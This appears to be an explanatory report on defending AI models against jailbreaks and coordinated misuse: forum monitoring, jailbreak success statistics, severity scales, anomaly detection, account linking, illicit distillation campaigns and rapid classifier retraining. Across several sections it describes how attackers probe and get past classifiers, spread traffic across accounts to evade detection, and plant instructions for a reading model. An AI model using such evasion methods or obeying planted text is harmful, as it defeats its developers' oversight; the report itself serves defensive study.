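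Running the tests takes little time compared with reading the posts. Ten questions for each of the 1,019 flagged posts make about 10,000 answers, which would take 17 minutes at PrompTrend's limit of ten requests a second, plus the judge's time. PrompTrend's own method, with 639 runs per prompt, would take about 18 hours. Testing would leave the analyst 31 alerts to read instead of 1,019, or about five hours of work instead of 170. The real saving would be smaller, because many posts leave out part of the prompt and somebody has to reconstruct it. If a seller describes a method without revealing it, the company can't test it without buying it, which raises legal questions.

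The engineer also has to decide beforehand what counts as a success. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's safety controls. Anthropic replied that the technique had not bypassed its safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Both could be true if the prompt got around only the model's own training.

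Old jailbreaks are worth keeping to test on the next model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes how 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tried its collection on successive Anthropic models. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing. 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks survive, but its results also show how quickly most of a collection can stop working.

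### How much forum material works: PrompTrend's results

Gasmi and colleagues tested their prompts on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They automatically reworded each prompt in 71 ways and ran every version on every model. Overall, 2.0% of the runs produced clearly harmful content, and the models refused in 52.9%. Most of the rest were ambiguous or partial answers. The success rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

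| Where the prompt came from | Prompts | Share of prompts | Success, all models | Success, Claude models | Success, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

These rates are shares of runs, not of prompts. Each prompt had 639 runs, so a rate of about 2% means that an average prompt succeeded about 13 times. Nearly every prompt may have worked at least once, or a few may have worked often and the rest never. The paper does not report which. Some of the automatic rewordings may also have ruined prompts that worked in their original form.

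Another set of results in the same paper gives success rates of 11.3% for prompts that the researchers had scored as low risk and 16.9% for those scored as moderate risk. The researchers probably counted a reworded prompt as a success if it worked on any of the nine models, since these results cover 22,152 tests, which is exactly 312 × 71. That would explain why the rates look inconsistent with the paper's other results. On that reading, about one in seven reworded prompts worked on at least one model. Someone who pasted a forum prompt into a single model in 2025 would usually have failed, but a patient attacker with several models to choose from had a fair chance.

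The number 312 is itself a problem because it includes duplicates. The researchers report 199,368 runs, which is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, although the 198 unique prompts would need only 126,522. They attribute the difference to repeated attempts after technical failures, but the exact match suggests that the duplicates were still in the tests, so widely copied prompts counted several times.

The researchers also describe Discord's 42.9% as the share of jailbreaks first seen there. The study was a snapshot that did not follow prompts from site to site, so the figure shows only where they collected the prompts. X was among the monitored platforms but is missing from the results. The differences between platforms are statistically significant but too small to justify the paper's advice that companies using Claude should concentrate on Discord.

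PrompTrend's risk score ran from 0 to 100 and gave equal weight to potential harm, technical sophistication and popularity in the community. No prompt scored above 47. Prompts scoring 42 to 47 had worked less often than those scoring 34 to 41, so the researchers moved the boundaries between risk levels. The score separated low-risk from moderate-risk prompts with 78% accuracy only after this change, and the researchers would need new data to show that it can make predictions.

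Those models are old now, and the gap in security between developers seems to have widened. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. A forum post that is harmless to one company may therefore be urgent for another.

### Rating severity

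Once a jailbreak passes the test, the company has to decide whether to respond immediately or wait. Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026 for jailbreaks that unlock computer-security tasks. It separately scores how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Staff can raise the level if they think it's too low, but they can't reduce it.

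Reach matters a great deal for forum reports. On one scale, a method that is already public gets the maximum score for being easy to find, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* instead measures reach by how many models and developers a jailbreak affects. Both scales give higher scores to more universal jailbreaks.

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax", after a paper summarised on the site Deep Paper. If a model produces ten plausible attack plans and only one works, the attacker needs an expert to identify it, and an expert has less need of the model. Anthropic's scale therefore gives a lower score when the output is unreliable.

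The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on the type of harm it enables. Anthropic's scale covers only computer security, while 0DIN's also includes the danger of the output in other fields, such as biological weapons. Severity also depends on what existing tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe then, but it would rate zero today because every scanner finds the flaw.

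PrompTrend's score gives more points to sophisticated techniques, while Anthropic's scale gives more points to techniques that need little skill. Anthropic's approach makes more sense for warning about coordinated attacks, because a crowd can use a simple method at once.

Who does the rating also matters. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 reached US officials within days of its release. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public altogether. Anthropic considered the reported jailbreak narrow and said it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company had an interest in a low rating, and AI Frontiers criticises developers for grading reports by criteria that outsiders can't see. Ferreira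 (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale in November 2026, modelled on the one for ordinary software flaws.

### From a report to a detection rule

At Cisco, reports that score above a threshold go into an analyst's queue. A language model drafts a summary with the technical details, the likely impact, an example of the attack and suggestions for detecting it. The model also creates tasks in the company's ticketing system. An analyst checks the draft against the original source. The tickets are important because a warning has to reach someone who can act on it. At an AI company, a jailbreak would go to a safeguards engineer, and a batch of stolen keys would go to the team that manages accounts.

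The quickest response is a detection rule written for YARA, a tool that malware analysts use to recognise files by patterns in their contents. A rule lists several patterns and a condition, such as requiring a prompt to contain at least two of three unusual phrases. Rules suit jailbreaks that people paste as templates but are less useful against reworded versions, so Cisco treats them as a stopgap while it retrains its classifiers.

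A person writes the rule, and software runs it against all the prompts Cisco has stored to check whether it would block legitimate users. The team compares the results with those of the previous set of rules and investigates anything unexpected. Next, it rescans a large collection of prompts with the complete defence in a staging environment, a copy of the system that no customer uses. Finally, the team releases the rule to customers in stages. It can also run the new version in "shadow" mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking anything. Old versions stay available, so the team can revert immediately.

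Cisco borrowed this caution from the antivirus industry, where faulty updates have broken customers' systems. Swanda and colleagues say the design has proved effective in production, but they do not report how long a rule takes to release, how many attacks the rules have stopped or how often the rules block harmless prompts.

### What automated reading still gets wrong

Slang makes harmful questions slightly harder for a language model to catch. In a study by Bossi and colleagues, a language-model filter blocked 89.6% of 347 harmful questions. It blocked 85.6% when the researchers rewrote the questions in the slang of crime forums, though many of those it let through were borderline. Language models have much more trouble identifying an attacker's methods. On a set of published threat reports, a tool in the same study found 46.4% of the techniques described, and only 19% of those it listed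 were correct. The researchers therefore had a person check its output.

Models also do worse on long texts. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested models on 350 real threat reports averaging about 3,000 words. Precision, the share of extracted details that were correct, was 0.76, compared with up to 0.89 in earlier studies of single sentences. The models also gave different answers to the same question and were overconfident. These were older models, but a long forum thread full of quotations and digressions poses the same kind of problem.

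*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) examines a classifier that sorts AI security incidents by type. The share of incidents that belonged in the category they were assigned ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst. A company that relied on an average across categories might never notice that its alerts about one kind of attack were mostly wrong.

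There is much less evidence about irony and images. All the forum and threat-report studies above used text, but people often share jailbreaks as screenshots, which software that reads only text will miss. Irony matters less when a post contains a complete prompt than when it announces a planned attack, because a prompt can be tested, with the same result whether or not the author was joking, while an announcement gives analysts nothing to test.

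Planted posts are harder to deal with. Someone who suspects that a company is reading a forum can fill it with invented jailbreaks, and a plausible fake takes as much testing as a real one. A post may also contain instructions meant for the model that reads it. Jailbreaks are written to manipulate language models, so a system that collects them is bound to encounter such text. Bossi and colleagues gave 845 published jailbreaks to a model used to detect them. It detected 92.8% and missed about 60, which could have reached the next model in the chain.

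## How does a coordinated attack show up in a company's own traffic?

An engineer's tests can show that a jailbreak works, but to find out whether people are using it, a company has to look at its own traffic. This traffic consists of the prompts, the answers, and the records attached to each request, such as the account, time and network address. Anomaly detection means finding activity that departs from the traffic's normal pattern. It can also reveal attacks that nobody discusses on a forum, such as one that a rival company plans internally.

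### The signals, and what can imitate them

When people paste a jailbreak from a forum, their prompts share most of their wording. Software can count the prompts that match a known template, or group similar prompts and flag any group that grows unusually fast. Both methods work even when the text looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an approximate version of a prompt from an illicit distillation campaign. The prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. A single prompt like this isn't evidence of an attack, but the pattern became clear when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

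A lot of legitimate traffic is as repetitive as attack traffic. A business that builds an app on a model sends each customer's question inside the same block of instructions, and researchers running a standard test reuse much the same wording around each question. These prompts usually come from one account or a few. A surge from hundreds of apparently unconnected accounts is more suspicious, although a prompt published in a popular newsletter would also cause one.

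A rise in classifier blocks can mean that people are looking for a way past the classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a rival laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then launched a larger attack using the techniques that had worked. A sudden drop in blocks after a burst may therefore mean that the attacker has found techniques that work.

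Blocks also rise when the company releases a stricter classifier, or when an epidemic in the news leads thousands of people to ask about viruses. Engineers can rule out the classifier change by running the old and new versions on the same sample of prompts. To rule out the news, they have to read some of what the classifier blocked.

New accounts that behave alike are another sign. An attacker's accounts might all sign up within the same hour, sit idle for the same number of days and then send requests at equal intervals. On the first morning of a course, 300 students can also sign up together and ask the same question, but their behaviour soon diverges, while accounts controlled by one program tend to stay alike.

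Accounts may also share a payment card, a network address or a device. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek ran accounts with shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic took this as an attempt to spread work across the accounts and avoid detection. But ordinary customers can share these details too. An office may pay for all its staff with one card, and mobile phone operators often put thousands of customers behind a single address.

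Stolen keys produce none of these signs, because the account is old and belongs to a paying customer. Anthropic reports that criminals used one such key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To detect this kind of misuse, the company has to compare the account's activity with its own history. A customer's activity will also change when it launches a new product, so the sensible first step is to ask the account's owner.

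### When is a rise large enough to matter?

Most of these signals are counts, which go up and down anyway. A fixed limit on the hourly count has to be fairly high, or every busy hour sets off an alarm, and then it misses a moderate rise that lasts all afternoon. The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for checking factory output, deals with this by adding up the excess from one hour to the next:

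S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is the count in hour t, such as the number of prompts that match a template, and μ is the normal hourly average. The allowance k is the amount above average that the company ignores each hour. S_t is the running total of the excess, S_(t−1) is the total an hour earlier, and the total starts at zero. Taking the larger of zero and the new total keeps a quiet night from pushing the total below zero and hiding an attack the next morning. The threshold h is how much excess must accumulate to trigger the alarm.

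Suppose that a template normally matches 20 prompts an hour, and the company chooses k = 5 and h = 40.

| Hour | Matching prompts | Excess over μ + k | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | +10 | 10 |
| 3 | 41 | +16 | 26 |
| 4 | 50 | +25 | 51 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fourth hour. A fixed limit of 60 prompts an hour would not have triggered an alarm. With h = 25, the alarm would have come an hour sooner, but more harmless rises would also set it off.

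Chance alone would almost never cause a false alarm. If people sent matching prompts independently at a steady average of 20 an hour, a rough calculation gives less than one false alarm in a thousand years at the original settings. But real users copy each other, follow the news and keep similar hours, so fads and school timetables cause false alarms that no choice of h can eliminate. The company can account for the regular schedules by using a different μ for each hour of the week.

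The test can also miss small or slow increases. A steady 30 matching prompts an hour triggers the alarm in the ninth hour, but a steady 24 never does, because the extra four are within the allowance. If the company keeps recalculating μ from recent traffic, an attack that grows slowly enough becomes part of the normal average.

### Why limits on single accounts fail

Limiting how much each account can do doesn't stop an attack spread across thousands of accounts. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and shown those customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Moonshot used a reseller's network of 5,380 accounts, which averaged under six requests each per day. An ordinary user can send that many while planning a holiday, so any limit low enough to stop Moonshot would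 also have stopped most paying customers.

The next table shows the same average for other campaigns. The April to June figures for Alibaba come from an Anthropic letter described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The rest come from Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
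|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | under 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 26 |
| Zhipu, one operation over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |

These are averages, and some accounts in each fleet probably did far more than others. A limit might have caught Alibaba's accounts on the busiest day. But one reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once, and spreading three million exchanges over that many accounts would lower the average to 150. People who use Claude to write software can exceed that in an ordinary day, because their coding tool sends a new request for every step.

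Checking the content of each exchange would not have helped much with Moonshot either. Its requests came from real customers with real questions, so they were probably about as varied as Claude's normal traffic. Anthropic describes a similar difficulty with a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages as invented people to at least 25,000 users. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so only someone who could connect the accounts could see the fraud.

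### Linking accounts

One way to connect accounts is graph clustering. In the graph, each point is an account, and each line joins two accounts that share a trace, such as a card or a device. Software then searches for groups of points with many lines among them, much as the 2023 study of jailbreak sharing grouped similar prompts.

Shared traces need weights, because some mean much more than others. Suppose a trace shared by n accounts has a weight of 1/n, and the software draws a line between two accounts only when the weights of their shared traces add up to at least 0.1. A card shared by four accounts has a weight of 0.25, which is enough to link them. A mobile operator's address shared by 8,000 accounts has a weight of about 0.0001, which is too small to link any of them on its own.

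If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, all three end up in one group even though A and C have nothing in common. Investigators can follow these chains from one careless account to a whole fleet, but one false link can merge an innocent company with a criminal network. Some clustering methods reduce this risk by splitting a group wherever only one or two links hold it together.

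In one of Anthropic's cases, an account had a randomly generated email address and connected through anonymising servers, but its operator had logged in through proxies that a banned account farm also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

Careful operators remove such traces. Alibaba's accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through ordinary homes, so few would have shared a card or an address. The company then has to rely on how the accounts behave. Anthropic lists "behavioral fingerprinting" among its defences without explaining it, but the general method is well known. Software describes each account with a list of numbers, such as its active hours, the usual gap between requests, the length of its prompts and the share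 of them that involve code. It then compares the lists. If two are very similar, the same program may be running both accounts.

This method works less well for popular software, because thousands of honest developers use the same coding tools and send requests in the same format. Unusual habits are better evidence. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of the campaign's traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Many customers try a new model on its first day, but hundreds of separate customers don't usually move the same work to it together. If a company bans one account and another takes over its unfinished task a minute later, the same operator probably runs both.

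Attackers can make their accounts less alike. Moonshot used several types of account in its earlier campaign, and Anthropic says this made the coordination harder to detect. One reseller mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The defender then sees a group of accounts in which some users are training a rival model and others are making ordinary requests, such as for help with an essay.

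A company's response to a suspected group of accounts should depend on how sure it is. Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation so it can act against them all together instead of banning them one at a time. When the signs are weaker, it can require users to verify their identity, which is a nuisance for honest customers but does no lasting harm. Three US security agencies have suggested the riskier step of subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive would be an ordinary customer getting worse answers with no way of knowing it. That objection is strong as long as outsiders don't know how often the linking methods are wrong, and Anthropic has not published an error rate for its own.

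### The distillation campaigns

The best-documented coordinated attacks in company traffic are illicit distillation campaigns. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it covertly and at scale. Because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, Chinese companies that want Claude's answers usually go through resellers, also called "transfer stations".

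In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies: MiniMax (over 13 million exchanges), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). The September report covers seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

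The Alibaba figures also show that detection alone achieved little. By 10 June, the date of its letter, Anthropic knew about the campaign and had counted 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June. If that count was complete, at least 122 million more took place by the end of July, and the daily rate more than tripled after 5 June. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later found older exchanges that it had missed. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

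Some resellers also save their customers' conversations with Claude, usually without telling them, and sell the transcripts to AI laboratories. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of this kind from data vendors. Such a buyer may never send the model any requests for that material, so the model's developer has no campaign to find in its logs, only ordinary use by the reseller's customers. MiniMax went further and used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax.

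Other developers have seen similar activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to copy the reasoning ability of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time. It attributes such attempts to companies and researchers worldwide, so a detector designed only to catch Chinese resellers would miss some of them.

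### How Anthropic named the companies

Linking accounts to each other doesn't identify who runs them, so Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata, and the servers behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior employees, and similar metadata led Anthropic to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans, and detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

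A match with a named employee is much stronger evidence than a Chinese network address, which any customer of a Chinese reseller might have. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify the matches. Shared resellers also make the totals less certain. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well, and Anthropic does not explain how it divided that traffic among the companies.

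Two US government statements support the accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's reports. The agencies may have relied partly on what Anthropic and other developers told them, so their advisory may not be fully independent confirmation. In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its new K3 model (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). Anthropic's own report fits this claim poorly. In that report, Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Opus, a less capable line of models, and the only company described as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave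 up.

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and The Next Web reports that none of the six companies in the agencies' advisory responded to requests for comment. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce says that the accusations lack any actual evidence and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry also points to how soon Chinese models come out after American ones, apparently to suggest that there was no time to copy them. That argument is weak if a campaign can switch to a new model within a day.

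Tian Feng, a Chinese expert, told the state-run Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Anthropic also has a stake in the dispute, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China.

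### Does the copying matter as much as Anthropic says?

Independent critics mostly accept that the traffic existed but question how much it helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February disclosure, calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for training a large model. It estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), enough to make a real difference to the later stages of training. It still expresses doubt that distillation was crucial, partly because a stronger model's answers sometimes make the weaker one worse and partly because the best models now depend on learning from their own attempts at a task.

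Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, also thinks the effect of distillation is oversold and doubts that Chinese laboratories would slow down much without it. The US agencies, by contrast, call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor in the developers' progress, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

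Both critical essays came out before the September figures. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Interconnects assumed, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be roughly 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times Interconnects' earlier estimate for the other two companies together. Not all of that was training material, because Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and engineering. The larger number makes "negligible" hard to defend for Alibaba, but it doesn't show how much the Qwen models improved. For a monitoring team, the size and method of the campaigns matter more than that dispute, because a campaign that barely improves a model can leave the same traces as one that improves it decisively.

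### Studying traffic without reading everyone's conversations

Most of the methods above work better with more text, and nearly all of that text comes from people who have done nothing wrong. In December 2024, Anthropic described a partial solution to this privacy problem, a system called Clio. A language model briefly summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups the summaries by meaning, and a model gives each group a title and a description. The system then discards groups that involve too few accounts and checks the rest for private information. The analyst sees a map of topics and their sizes instead of the conversations.

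Clio groups conversations by what people are doing, so it can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. In September 2024, Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but similar prompts across the accounts revealed the network. Anthropic has also used Clio to find people reselling access to Claude.

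Later systems extend the idea. In 2025 Anthropic described a method for agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can notice harm that is apparent only when actions are repeated. Urania, which a group at Google published the same year, adds differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results would hardly change if any one conversation were missing.

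A rule that hides small groups to protect users' privacy also hides small attacks. If the minimum were 50 accounts, 20 people testing a new jailbreak would not appear on the map until enough others had joined them, and by then the warning would no longer be early. A company can let a few investigators see smaller groups, but then they know more about its users.

A company that deletes conversations after 30 days cannot search further back for earlier uses of a newly discovered template. The "Anarchy" jailbreaks of 2023 took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, so a company with 30-day retention that first read about them on Reddit would have lost the first 112 days of evidence.

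Under a zero-retention contract, the company agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. Classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, and the company normally keeps billing records. The cumulative-sum test can also work, since it needs only the current count and the previous total. But the company can't search past prompts for a template it didn't know about at the time, or read what a suspicious group of accounts was doing.

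In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude and used a zero-retention service to hide what the researchers asked. Its developers did their own programming through resellers outside that service, which is probably why Anthropic learned so much about the platform. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention arrangements.

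## What is gained by combining the two, and how fast can a defence follow?

Forum monitoring can show how an attack works before there is any sign of how many people are using it. Anomaly detection can count the requests but often can't identify where they came from. A company that does both can use each to fill gaps in the other and can usually start a repair sooner.

### Searching in both directions

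When an analyst finds a working jailbreak on a forum, the company can search stored traffic for it, which is known as retrospective search. The earliest match shows when people started using the method, and the number of matching accounts shows how far it has spread. If the earliest match is older than the post, someone was using the method before it became public, and those early accounts deserve a closer look.

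The search can also start from the traffic. Suppose that 400 accounts begin sending prompts with the same odd phrase on the same afternoon. An analyst who searches the forums for the phrase may find the explanation within minutes, such as a popular newsletter or a jailbreak posted with advice on opening new accounts. A jailbreak thread may also contain newer versions of the prompt that nobody has tried on the company's model yet. Finding no source is weak evidence of a private group or a single operator.

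Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *JailbreakHunter*, an early tool for matching logged conversations with publicly reported jailbreaks. They used two public collections, of one million and more than 500,000 conversations, and 666 jailbreaks that other researchers had gathered from social platforms. The software compares texts by meaning, as PrompTrend does, and maps them so that similar texts lie close together. It marks the regions where OpenAI's moderation tool flagged many of the model's answers. An analyst can pick one of those regions, open a conversation and read it beside the most similar reported jailbreaks.

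The tool can also find jailbreaks that are missing from the reported set. In one trial, a researcher looked at 399 flagged conversations with GPT-4 and noticed a group of 28 that lay apart from the reported jailbreaks. The model had produced flagged content in 25 of them, and many of the prompts began almost identically. The tool's collection did not include this method, but an internet search showed that another paper had already described it.

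Eight of the nine experts who tried the tool agreed that it made jailbreaks easy to identify. But Jin and colleagues did not measure how many jailbreaks it missed or how often it led people to harmless conversations. They also expect it to struggle with more than ten million items, and Anthropic attributed 150 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

### What two signals are worth together

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a second signal adds:

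odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears during a campaign than at other times. Suppose the odds of a campaign in a given week are 1 to 99. A forum signal appears in 80% of the weeks with a campaign and 8% of the others, so its ratio is 10. A traffic alarm goes off in 80% of the weeks with a campaign and 4% of the others, so its ratio is 20.

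| What the company knows | Odds of a campaign | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Forum signal, traffic not yet checked | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
| Traffic alarm, forums not yet checked | 20 to 99 | about 17% |
| Both, if they are independent | 200 to 99 | about 67% |
| Both, if one viral post often causes both | 20 to 99 | about 17% |

Neither forum chatter nor a traffic alarm is convincing alone, but together they make a campaign more likely than not. This holds only if the two signals are independent, meaning that chatter doesn't itself make an alarm more likely, either during a campaign or when there is none.

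In practice, the two signals often give false alarms together, because a viral post can produce both forum chatter and a surge of harmless traffic from curious users. Suppose that in weeks without a campaign, a forum signal raises the chance of a traffic alarm from the usual 4% to 40%. The alarm's ratio is then only 80 divided by 40, or 2, and the two signals together give a 17% chance of a campaign, the same as the traffic alarm alone.

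Analysts can reduce this problem by looking for evidence that a fad wouldn't produce. For example, they can count only the matching prompts that ask for something prohibited, or check whether the accounts opened on the same day. An advertisement for stolen keys and a sudden change in the behaviour of old accounts are also less likely to share an innocent cause.

Quiet traffic is also evidence. In this example, if a forum signal appears but the traffic alarm stays silent, the probability of a campaign drops from 9% to about 2%. This drop applies only to campaigns already under way. Traffic will be quiet while people are still planning an attack, so a company that waits for the traffic alarm loses some or all of its lead time.

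### How rapid response works

Rapid response means retraining or adjusting a safeguard within hours or days of learning about a new jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to building an unbreakable defence, since people had broken even advanced defences within hours of their release. The process has five steps.

1. Someone reports a jailbreak, or the company finds one in its traffic, and an engineer confirms that it works.
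2. A language model writes many variants that use the same method to ask different forbidden questions.
3. Engineers retrain the classifier on the variants, mixed with ordinary harmless prompts.
4. They test the new classifier on other harmless prompts to see how often it raises a false alarm.
5. They release it, preferably in stages.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea with six families of attack against three models, each with a classifier checking its inputs. They gave the defence one successful example from each family, and a language model then made 1,000 attempts at writing variants of it. They compared five ways of using this material. Retraining the classifier worked best, cutting the success rate of attacks from the same families by a factor of more than 240 and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15.

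Simple text patterns, similar to Cisco's detection rules, also did well against the original attacks but lost much more of their effectiveness against the altered ones. The other three methods were training a simpler classifier, showing the existing classifier similar attacks as examples, and adding protective text to each user's prompt.

Without the variants, about 12% of attacks got past the retrained classifier, counting the original and altered versions together. With all 1,000 attempts per family, about 1.3% did. A monitoring team may therefore need only one complete, working prompt from a forum, which is useful because posts about a new method can be scarce in its first few hours.

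The researchers chose the altered attacks themselves, and nobody studied the retrained classifier to find a way around it. Real attackers would study it, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the response works might be able to exploit its weaknesses.

### How long a response takes in practice

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts that people wrote while trying to break the company's classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

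Dividing the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, because a deployed classifier also has to stop attacks that come after its training. But both halves came from the same testing programme, so the later attacks were probably more like the earlier ones than attacks from outsiders would be.

Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create the classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it. Deploying a new classifier can then take days. According to its response plan, the company can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, but if an attack reveals a fundamental weakness, the fix may take weeks or months. People can therefore keep using a jailbreak for much longer than the 40 minutes it takes to create a classifier.

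The new classifier also blocked more legitimate questions. On one set of difficult biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believes that training on more harmless biology material would probably reduce false alarms, but it does not report trying this.

More recent figures come from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a guardrail, which is a classifier that screens what people send to AI applications. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated the guardrail since April 2026. Staff collect new jailbreak methods from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. They prepare at least 30 examples of each method, and software does most of the remaining work.

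| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare the examples | about 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless | about 5 hours |
| Software checks the samples and selects the most useful ones | about 3 hours |
| The guardrail is ready after retraining | about 6 hours |
| Extra training, if the first result falls short | about 8 hours |

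The total is 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that the models had little training material for.

Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the test sets come mainly from the company's own traffic. The 16 hours also exclude the review before release and, apparently, the time to find 30 examples. For a jailbreak that appears once on a closed forum, finding the examples could take longer than all the other stages together.

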